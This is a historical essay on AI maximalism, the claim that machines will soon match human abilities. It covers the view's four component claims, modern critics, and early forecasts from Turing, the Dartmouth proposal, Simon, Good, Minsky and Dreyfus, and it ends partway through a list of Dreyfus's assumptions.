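# AI Maximalism and Its Critics: A History of the Claim That Machines Will Soon Match Human Abilities

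## What AI maximalism claims and what its critics deny

AI maximalism is the view that artificial intelligence will soon match or surpass people in nearly every domain and will then transform institutions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes its current form as three predictions, which he calls imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. Many people who work on AI and its safety now share these predictions.

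Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems would take over most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, speeding up progress. An older name for it is the intelligence explosion. The loop should quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but superintelligence would do so very shortly after it arrived, perhaps fitting a hundred years of technological progress into ten.

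The predictions depend on one another. Superintelligence might come without the feedback loop, but probably much later, and it would transform little if nobody could put it to use. Williams also points out that each prediction is about both where AI is heading and how fast. Someone can agree about the direction and still doubt that AI will get there in a few years, which is roughly his own position.

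### A loose label

Williams writes of the "superintelligence perspective". "AI maximalism" is a recent term without a fixed meaning, and many of the people it fits do not use it. The essayist Freddie deBoer applies it to his opponents in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he complains that AI maximalists meet every objection by insisting that some projected future will simply happen. The writer David Shapiro applies it to himself. In *The simple case for AI maximalism (and what that means)* he says he is an AI maximalist in the way he is an electricity maximalist, meaning that he expects AI to saturate the future as electricity saturates the present. This is a milder doctrine because, although Shapiro hopes for the end of wage labour, his comparison with electricity involves neither a date nor a superintelligence.

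A related term is narrower. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write of "scaling maximalists", who expect today's kind of AI to reach human level mainly through more computing power. (Language models drafted most of that study, and staff at RAND, an American research organisation, directed and checked the work.)

Maximalists disagree about whether the prospect is good. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has called the coming future "unimaginably great". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats whether AI will transform society as a question that comes before whether the transformation will help or harm, and notes that public debate tends to skip to the second question.

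The division into "doomers" and "boosters" is therefore a poor guide to who is a maximalist. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, among those who warn of the dangers, and he is also one of the best-known forecasters of very capable AI in the near term. It puts Yann LeCun among those who want to go faster, but LeCun thinks the industry's main method cannot reach human-level intelligence.

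### Four claims and their critics

LeCun's case is easier to place once the view is in pieces. It contains four claims:

- Possibility: a machine can, in principle, match human abilities across the board.
- Method: the techniques now in use lead to such a machine.
- Timing: it will arrive soon, which at present usually means within years.
- Social effect: once it exists, work, science and government will change quickly.

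Williams's predictions assume that machines can match human abilities, and they mix claims about method and timing. Imminent self-improvement, for example, involves both, since it requires current techniques to produce a competent AI researcher within a few years.

Those who deny that machines could ever match human abilities are mainly philosophers. Fisher and Severini name John Searle and Colin McGinn as the leading defenders of this position, and attribute to them the view that intelligence arises only from biological evolution, so that computers could at most assist a biological mind. Williams rejects any such barrier, arguing that a sceptic who faces the facts should not assume that human capabilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could replicate. A critic may also hold that a computer understands nothing and still grant that it could one day do any job a person does.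 That view is compatible with maximalism, which concerns what machines will be able to do.

Critics who deny the claim about method say that engineers are taking the wrong approach, or one that will fall short of matching human abilities. The main approach has changed over the decades. In symbolic AI, dominant from the 1950s to the 1980s, programmers represent facts as explicit symbols and write rules for manipulating them. A program for diagnosing infections might contain a rule that links certain symptoms and test results to a likely bacterium. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the program gave its answer, but someone has to think of every rule and write it down.

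A neural network has no such list of rules. Its behaviour comes from a great many numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each simple unit affects the others. The Week's *The god in the machine* compares these connections to the synapses of the brain. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, so nobody can simply read it off.

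A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, as with ChatGPT and Claude. Today's argument over method is mostly about these systems. In 1965 it was about hand-written rules, so a criticism that was correct then does not automatically apply to language models.

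Those who think current methods are enough point out that models have improved predictably as developers increased computation and data over several orders of magnitude. They see no principled reason for this pattern to stop, though they allow for modest design improvements along the way. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that standard language models lack sensory grounding, the ability to plan, and a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that would let them predict the results of an action. He thinks more computation will not supply these. He has proposed a different design that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text.

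Yet LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible and may not be far off. According to Sarma and colleagues, he said in 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. Some maximalists could accept that timeline, though he rejects their method. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more doubtful about neural networks in general. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he looks back on a campaign, begun in 2022, against the idea that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

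One version of the objection to method is especially serious for Williams's scenario. Some critics suspect that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. If they are right, the feedback loop never starts, however much routine programming AI takes over, and people will have to supply the missing ideas.

Critics of the timing claim often just offer a later date. Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, after some targeted innovations, and others who put it in the 2050s or beyond because they think deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has fundamental limits. Other critics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over the long term, and Fisher and Severini class Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, among them. That doubt applies to a confident forecast of "not before 2060" as much as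 to one of "by 2030".

Some critics dispute the claim about social effect but may accept everything else. Sarma and colleagues call them economic sceptics and separate three events that forecasters tend to conflate: the first appearance of a capability, its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Economic sceptics expect delays from regulation, legal liability, the slow reorganisation of firms and the need for robots and factories. They cite the electrification of American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Maximalists reply that software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and that a sufficiently capable AI could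 help with its own installation. The sceptics answer that signing up for a service is very different from rebuilding a company around it.

Other critics argue that the goal is ill-defined, or that talk of it serves particular interests, without directly denying any of the four claims. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term's popularity creates an illusion of agreement about what it refers to. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, contends that the promise of imminent AGI tilts policy debates in those firms' favour. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported for the news agency AFP that many AI researchers regard the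 companies' claims as marketing.

The complaint about definitions is serious because a forecast of something undefined can never be proved wrong. The complaint about interests explains why a company would make a forecast, but companies sometimes profit from correct forecasts. Those interests can also indirectly affect whether a forecast comes true. Fisher and Severini suggest that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first.

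### What evidence could settle

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, sorts disagreements by what could resolve them. Accumulating evidence can shift forecasts, and research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes. Disputes over definitions and values require translation or negotiation. Evidence can help settle most of the argument over maximalism, though different claims require different evidence.

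A single machine that matched human abilities would prove that such machines are possible, but no number of failed attempts could prove them impossible. To do that, a critic would have to identify something that people do and no machine could do, and then show why.

A failed prediction about when machines will match human abilities does not show that they never can. Suppose a scientist predicts that machines will do all human work within twenty years, and they do not. The scientist assumed that such machines can exist, that the methods of the day would produce them, and that the work would go at a certain pace. At least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the failure does not show which. The scientist may have had the wrong method, or the right method and far too little computing power.

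Failed forecasts are evidence about how reliable forecasters are. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. This record is a reason to discount new forecasts.

The claim about method is best tested on tasks unlike those in the training data. Both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so higher scores alone do little to settle the dispute. Results on less familiar tasks have begun to appear. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. It is weaker evidence about other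 human work, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, which lets a model keep trying after it fails, and nobody has a comparable checker for running a school.

The dispute over method may also end without a clear winner, because believers allow for incremental improvements to current designs and the milder critics ask only for targeted innovations. If the first AGI is a language model with some new component attached, both sides will claim to have been right.

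The claim about timing seems the easiest to test, because a forecast can be checked once its date passes. Until then, people have to extrapolate from trends, and a trend that will keep accelerating can look just like one that is about to level off. Critics can also mistake one for the other. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, a prominent opponent of exponential forecasts, fitted a curve that levels off to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising.

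On the maximalist side, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *The Three AI Pills*, from August 2026, that it is coherent, though in his view mistaken, to expect AI to improve greatly and then level off short of superintelligence. He would give that position more weight if progress showed clearly diminishing returns for a sustained period. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in an assessment cited by Williams that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Supporting the self-improvement prediction requires evidence like this about the speed of progress. The share of research work that AI performs is weaker evidence because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a laboratory might need ever more automation just to keep up its existing pace.

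The claim about social effect is the hardest to test early. Economists can measure productivity, wages and employment, but small effects could mean either that AI will change the economy slowly or that it is still in its first years and will later change the economy a great deal, as electricity did. Maximalists add that figures from today's systems are weak evidence about systems able to remove the obstacles to their own use. Sarma and colleagues concede that the question may stay open until real firms use far more capable systems and regulators oversee them.

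## The first predictions, 1950 to 1970

Between 1950 and 1970 a few mathematicians and computer scientists made nearly every claim that AI maximalists make today. They held that machines could match the human mind, proposed ways to achieve this, predicted when it would happen and described how work would change. Most of their dates were far too early. But some of the predictions that people now mock were more careful than their reputation suggests, and the man said to have made the most extravagant one denied making it.

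### Turing's imitation game

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides looks and voices, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a body, and the questions can range from sonnets to chess.

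Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He also thought that by 2000 educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his prediction. In an introduction to Turing, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy. Turing based his numbers on a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from ten billion binary digits to a million billion. He inclined to the low end, supposed that most of the storage held visual impressions, and concluded that a billion digits should be enough to play the imitation game. The computer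 he used at Manchester held about 165,000. He trusted engineers to close that gap, so the remaining problem was programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might write a billion in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

Since that was hardly practical, Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter it and try again, in a process like evolution but faster. The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments. Turing expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine, which is also true of people who train neural networks.

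Computers had the predicted storage by 2000. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer had many times that on its hard disk. But no program had convincingly passed the test, and none did until large language models, about 25 years later.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that three AI systems, given suitable instructions, passed at least half the time, so participants did no better than chance at telling the person from the machine. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a review of such experiments, the pair found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a persona. The review also describes a much larger game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner and identified the bots correctly only 60% of the time. All these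 results meet the standard Turing set, although two minutes is less than he allowed.

Newer models have done well in longer Turing tests, although for a while short time limits seemed to explain machines' success. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the three-player game with GPT-4 and no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin called claims of a pass premature. But the newer models in Jones and Bergen's study passed in conversations of fifteen minutes as well as five, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, without a time limit, in games that lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail because training data contains little Finnish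 and spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide. Many judges erred because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With only 36 judges, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but its results rule out the near-perfect detection that Temtsin found.

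Passing the Turing test has not settled whether machines match people generally. Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Turing hoped that interrogators would ask about almost every field of human endeavour, but few people do that in a short chat with a stranger.

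### The Dartmouth conjecture

The field got its name from a funding application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956. The group would work from the conjecture that every part of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to imitate it.

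This conjecture is a claim about what is possible, but it also suggests a method, which is to work out how people think, write it down exactly and program a computer to do the same. Turing's child machine, by contrast, would have learned abilities that nobody had described. Neural networks support the conjecture only loosely, since engineers describe only how the networks learn.

The Dartmouth proposal was less rash about timing than its reputation suggests. It predicted a significant advance on one or more of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement, if a carefully chosen group worked on them for a summer. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, wrote in his own section that it was unclear how many years or generations it would take to build a machine with real originality. Still, the predicted advance was a lot to expect in two months. *The errors,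 insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judges the forecast wildly inaccurate, but adds that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, since the people making it knew more about the problem than almost anyone else.

They also thought computers were already nearly good enough. The major obstacle, they wrote, was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Today's believers in scaling hold almost the opposite view. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, went further and said it was unlikely but possible that the IBM 704, given more memory, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher who checked the original sources of many early forecasts, notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

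### Programs that seemed to reason

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon soon wrote a program that made the conjecture look plausible. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. A proof is a chain of permitted steps from the axioms to the theorem. A computer could try every chain in turn, but with ten options at each step, there are a hundred million chains of eight steps.

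The Logic Theorist avoided most of this work by using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee an answer. It started from the theorem and worked backwards:

1. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would turn into the target if one expression were swapped for another.
2. Failing that, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies the target". It then had only to prove A.
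3. If the target itself had the form "A implies C", it looked for a known statement "A implies B" and tried to prove "B implies C".
4. It put each new subproblem on a list and began again, until it reached something already known or ran out of time or memory.

One of the simplest theorems is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". The proof starts from the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

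Newell and Simon's program proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an early attack on the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus points out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Wang used a procedure certain to settle any statement of that kind, so these theorems did not require heuristics. But most problems have no such procedure, and Newell and Simon wanted heuristics for those.

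Their General Problem Solver, two years later, was a more direct attempt at a general method. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. For someone at home who wants to be at the office, the difference is distance, and driving reduces it. If the car has a flat tyre, the new goal is to change the tyre, and if the jack is at a neighbour's house, the next goal is to fetch it. The program repeats the comparison for each new goal and returns to the earlier goal once it has reached the new one.

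The program can apply this procedure to subjects other than cars or logic once the programmer supplies a description of the situation, a list of actions and a table showing which differences each action reduces. It solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Newell and Simon also compared the program's steps with a record of a person's problem-solving and found that they matched to some extent. If people solve problems this way, and a machine can do the same in any subject, then programmers might be able to cover the rest of human thought mostly by adding tables.

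But much of the intelligence was in the tables, because someone had to decide what counted as a situation, which actions to list and which differences mattered. In a puzzle, the rules settle most of those choices. In 1961 Newell and Simon claimed only a good first approximation to a theory of "certain kinds of thinking". In December 1962 Newell conceded that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved.

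### Four predictions for 1967

Simon was bolder in a talk at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted four narrower achievements within ten years.

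Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. Their own program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and Dreyfus reported in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

Deep Blue's method mattered as much as its late arrival. Early researchers had valued chess because they believed that understanding how to play it well would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on specially built chips, scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. A grandmaster considers very few positions by comparison. Deep Blue played better than any person,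 but its method left it unable to do anything else, which showed that a machine could excel at chess without broader intelligence.

Their forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem briefly seemed on course. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter found an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby said the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they did not. In 1996 an automatic prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, though people had posed the question. By 2026 AI systems were helping to prove famous conjectures, and critics could no longer reasonably call the prediction false, though it was about sixty years late.

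The prediction about music is harder to assess. Simon and Newell said that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, but they didn't say which critics or how many. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a competent judge had told Simon that the result was interesting. No computer composer had won general acclaim by 1967. In the 1990s, pieces by David Cope's program in the style of Bach fooled some audiences, which suggests the goal was reachable, though critics could still disagree about the music's value.

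They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. By the late 1960s many psychologists were describing memory and attention as information processing, and some wrote programs to test their ideas, but most theories in psychology never took either form.

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. The blog Conversable Economist suggests that people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties. The forecasters also wrongly assumed that harder problems would mainly need more of what had worked on small, exactly defined ones.

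### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, went further than Simon by asking what would happen once a machine could design machines. In 1959 he supposed that such a machine might cost $100 million. Its owners could have it design a better one, the better one would design its own successor, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science, and people would no longer need to work. In 1965 he gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can.

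The improvements might not keep coming quickly. Suppose each redesign adds a fixed multiple, k, of the ability gained from the one before. If k is a half, the gains never total more than twice the first one. If k is 1 or more, their total grows without limit. Good's explosion requires k to stay at 1 or above for many rounds, and nobody in the 1960s could measure it. In 1950 Turing had made a similar comparison between ideas and neutrons entering an atomic pile. In most minds, he wrote, an idea produces on average less than one further idea and the activity dies out, but in a few it sets off a growing chain. He asked whether a machine could be made to produce such a chain, but did not have an answer.

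In 1962, Good based his optimism on evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to the equivalent of a baby would mainly take money, and a baby Newton would take a little more. Yet how long an ability took to evolve may be a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Language models later learned mathematics without first learning to move around in the world as a lizard does.

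His dates moved as the work went on:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

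Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date back by about fifteen years, four more than had passed, though the two predictions had slightly different targets. He gave ranges and conditions with his guesses, which few of his contemporaries did. His failed dates count only against his timing, because no machine of the kind he described existed to start the self-improvement loop.

### Who would still have work

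In his best-known sentence, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at.

Suppose a machine can process a hundred invoices while a clerk processes one, and can dig two ditches while a labourer digs one. If machine time is scarce, a firm still gets more done by giving the machine the invoices and the person the digging, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough, unpredictable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some unprogrammed problem-solving and face-to-face services.

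The context changes Simon's prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, so Simon could expect people to go on working and still mean exactly what he wrote about the machines. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980. His sentence was a much milder claim about employment than it sounds, although comparative advantage implies only that people would have some role, not that they would earn good wages.

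Simon also expected computers to take on higher-level work in firms. In the 1957 talk he observed that operations research had helped the factory manager and the production clerk far more than the vice-president. Most executive decisions, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, have no formula and no numerical goal. Simon expected heuristic programs to handle these decisions too. By 1960, he expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and more of the maintenance of the system that did it.

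In March 1964 a committee of academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum with a more drastic warning. *The Triple Revolution* predicted that computers joined to self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. It argued that jobs could then no longer distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and in human rights.) The memorandum treated this change as already under way, but American unemployment fell below 4% in 1966. The committee may have been describing a real possibility, but it was wrong to think that the automation of its own day was the start of it.

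### The *Life* quotation and the doubters

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky reportedly said it could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would educate itself to genius level within months. Writers still cite this as the classic example of early hype.

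Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and called the quotation made up in an interview published in 1997. The evidence Muehlhauser collected favours him. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, gave Turing's first name as "Ronald" and described a machine that could travel about the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own account is not fully reliable either. He later recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another Dartmouth proposer, that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

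Even without the disputed quotation, Minsky's writings show that he was too optimistic. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Others at the same meetings were not persuaded. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but on the same panel he identified the weak point in its conjecture. He said a computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only if someone could describe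 the brain exactly, and nobody could. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network, but in 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years and, without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time.

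In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He proposed that until then people and computers work as partners, with people setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work. He allowed perhaps five years to develop such partnerships and fifteen to use them, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

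## Early critics and official reviews, 1960 to 1974

By 1960 critics could check some of the early forecasts against results. Machine translation had the fullest record, because American government agencies were paying for it and could compare its output with human translations. A researcher in the field concluded that its goal was out of reach, and a philosopher then extended this argument to most of AI. Funding fell after official reviews in the United States and Britain.

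### The box in the pen

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page. The system had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six rules of grammar, but Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research.

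The early programs were mainly mechanical dictionaries, which replaced words or parts of words one after another. But many words have several meanings, and a translator has to pick one. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave an example that he thought no program could handle. A boy called John finds his toy box after looking for it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen."

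A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each. An English reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Grammar does not settle the meaning, because the sentence has the same structure either way. The reader relies on knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, which dictionaries and grammar books do not mention. A programmer could add a special rule about boxes and pens, but it would not help with the next ambiguous sentence.

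The obvious remedy was to give the machine an encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than seven, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. This argument is weaker than his earlier example, because a machine can work out such facts from one fact and a rule of arithmetic instead of storing them all. Finding the relevant fact among a great many is a harder problem.

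Bar-Hillel did not believe that a machine could translate consistently well unless it could learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word. Language models now translate such sentences correctly because they have learned from enormous amounts of text which things people put inside which others. He was right that translation takes more than a dictionary and a grammar, but wrong that no "imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen".

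In 1964 the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to find out why progress in machine translation was so slow. According to Hutchins (2014), the committee reported in November 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee was judging value for money and left open whether a machine could ever translate well. A few systems were already in use, including one at the US Air Force, and many of their readers were content with a rough translation if it came quickly.

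According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. Hutchins's later *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) says that American research nearly stopped for more than a decade. The report was more positive about computational linguistics, but *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, says later writers mostly forgot that message.

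### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought translation was typical of the whole field. In his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that each branch of AI had an early, dramatic success on simple tasks and then ran into unexpected difficulties. Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, for example, beat a former Connecticut champion, but in nine years chess programs had gone only from playing badly on a six-by-six board to playing badly on a full one. In 1957 one researcher promised that a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance within about two years. By 1963 an expert at Harvard expected machines to read little beyond ordinary typescript.

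AI researchers described their programs as progress towards human intelligence. Dreyfus wrote that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to infer from success on a simple version of a problem that the same approach will solve the whole problem.

Some first steps do lead to the goal, however. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and people who took it as a sign of things to come were right. To show that early AI programs were not such a step, Dreyfus had to show that the remaining problems were different in kind from those already solved. He therefore described three human capacities that he thought programs lacked.

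Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for the marginal awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's experiments first remarked that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". The player had not checked the pieces one at a time. Simon supposed that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious counting was so fast and accurate, the player switched to a slow, conscious version instead of letting the unconscious one run until it produced the best move.

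People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. To let a program plan its proofs in logic, Newell and Simon divided its twelve operations into eight essential ones, which made large changes to a formula, and four inessential ones. The program could then plan with the essential operations and fill in the rest later. But the researchers had made the division themselves before the program started. Dreyfus thought this was the step that required insight, and that only drudgery was left for the machine.

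Dreyfus thought translation depended most on ambiguity tolerance, the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches when a parent says it to a child in a crowd and a mile when one scientist says it to another at a nuclear test site. The listener does not need an exact distance. A computer, Dreyfus argued, has to remove every ambiguity before it can begin. But the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words that are just as ambiguous, so the program cannot settle the meaning of any word without first settling the others.

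Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity by how far it depends on these capacities:

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, theorems with a sure method of proof | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems without a sure method | Slight |
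| Non-formal | Riddles, natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus thought the non-formal area was closed to machines in principle, and he used betting on horses as an example. Age, jockey and past results are usually enough to go on, but occasionally it matters that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every factor that might matter, but if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes lose to an intelligent person. A second program could select the relevant factors, but it would need a third to determine what counted as relevant. He recommended that people and computers work together, with the person zeroing in and the machine counting out.

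In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced the field's optimism to four assumptions:

- Biological: at some level the brain works by discrete operations, like a computer's switches.
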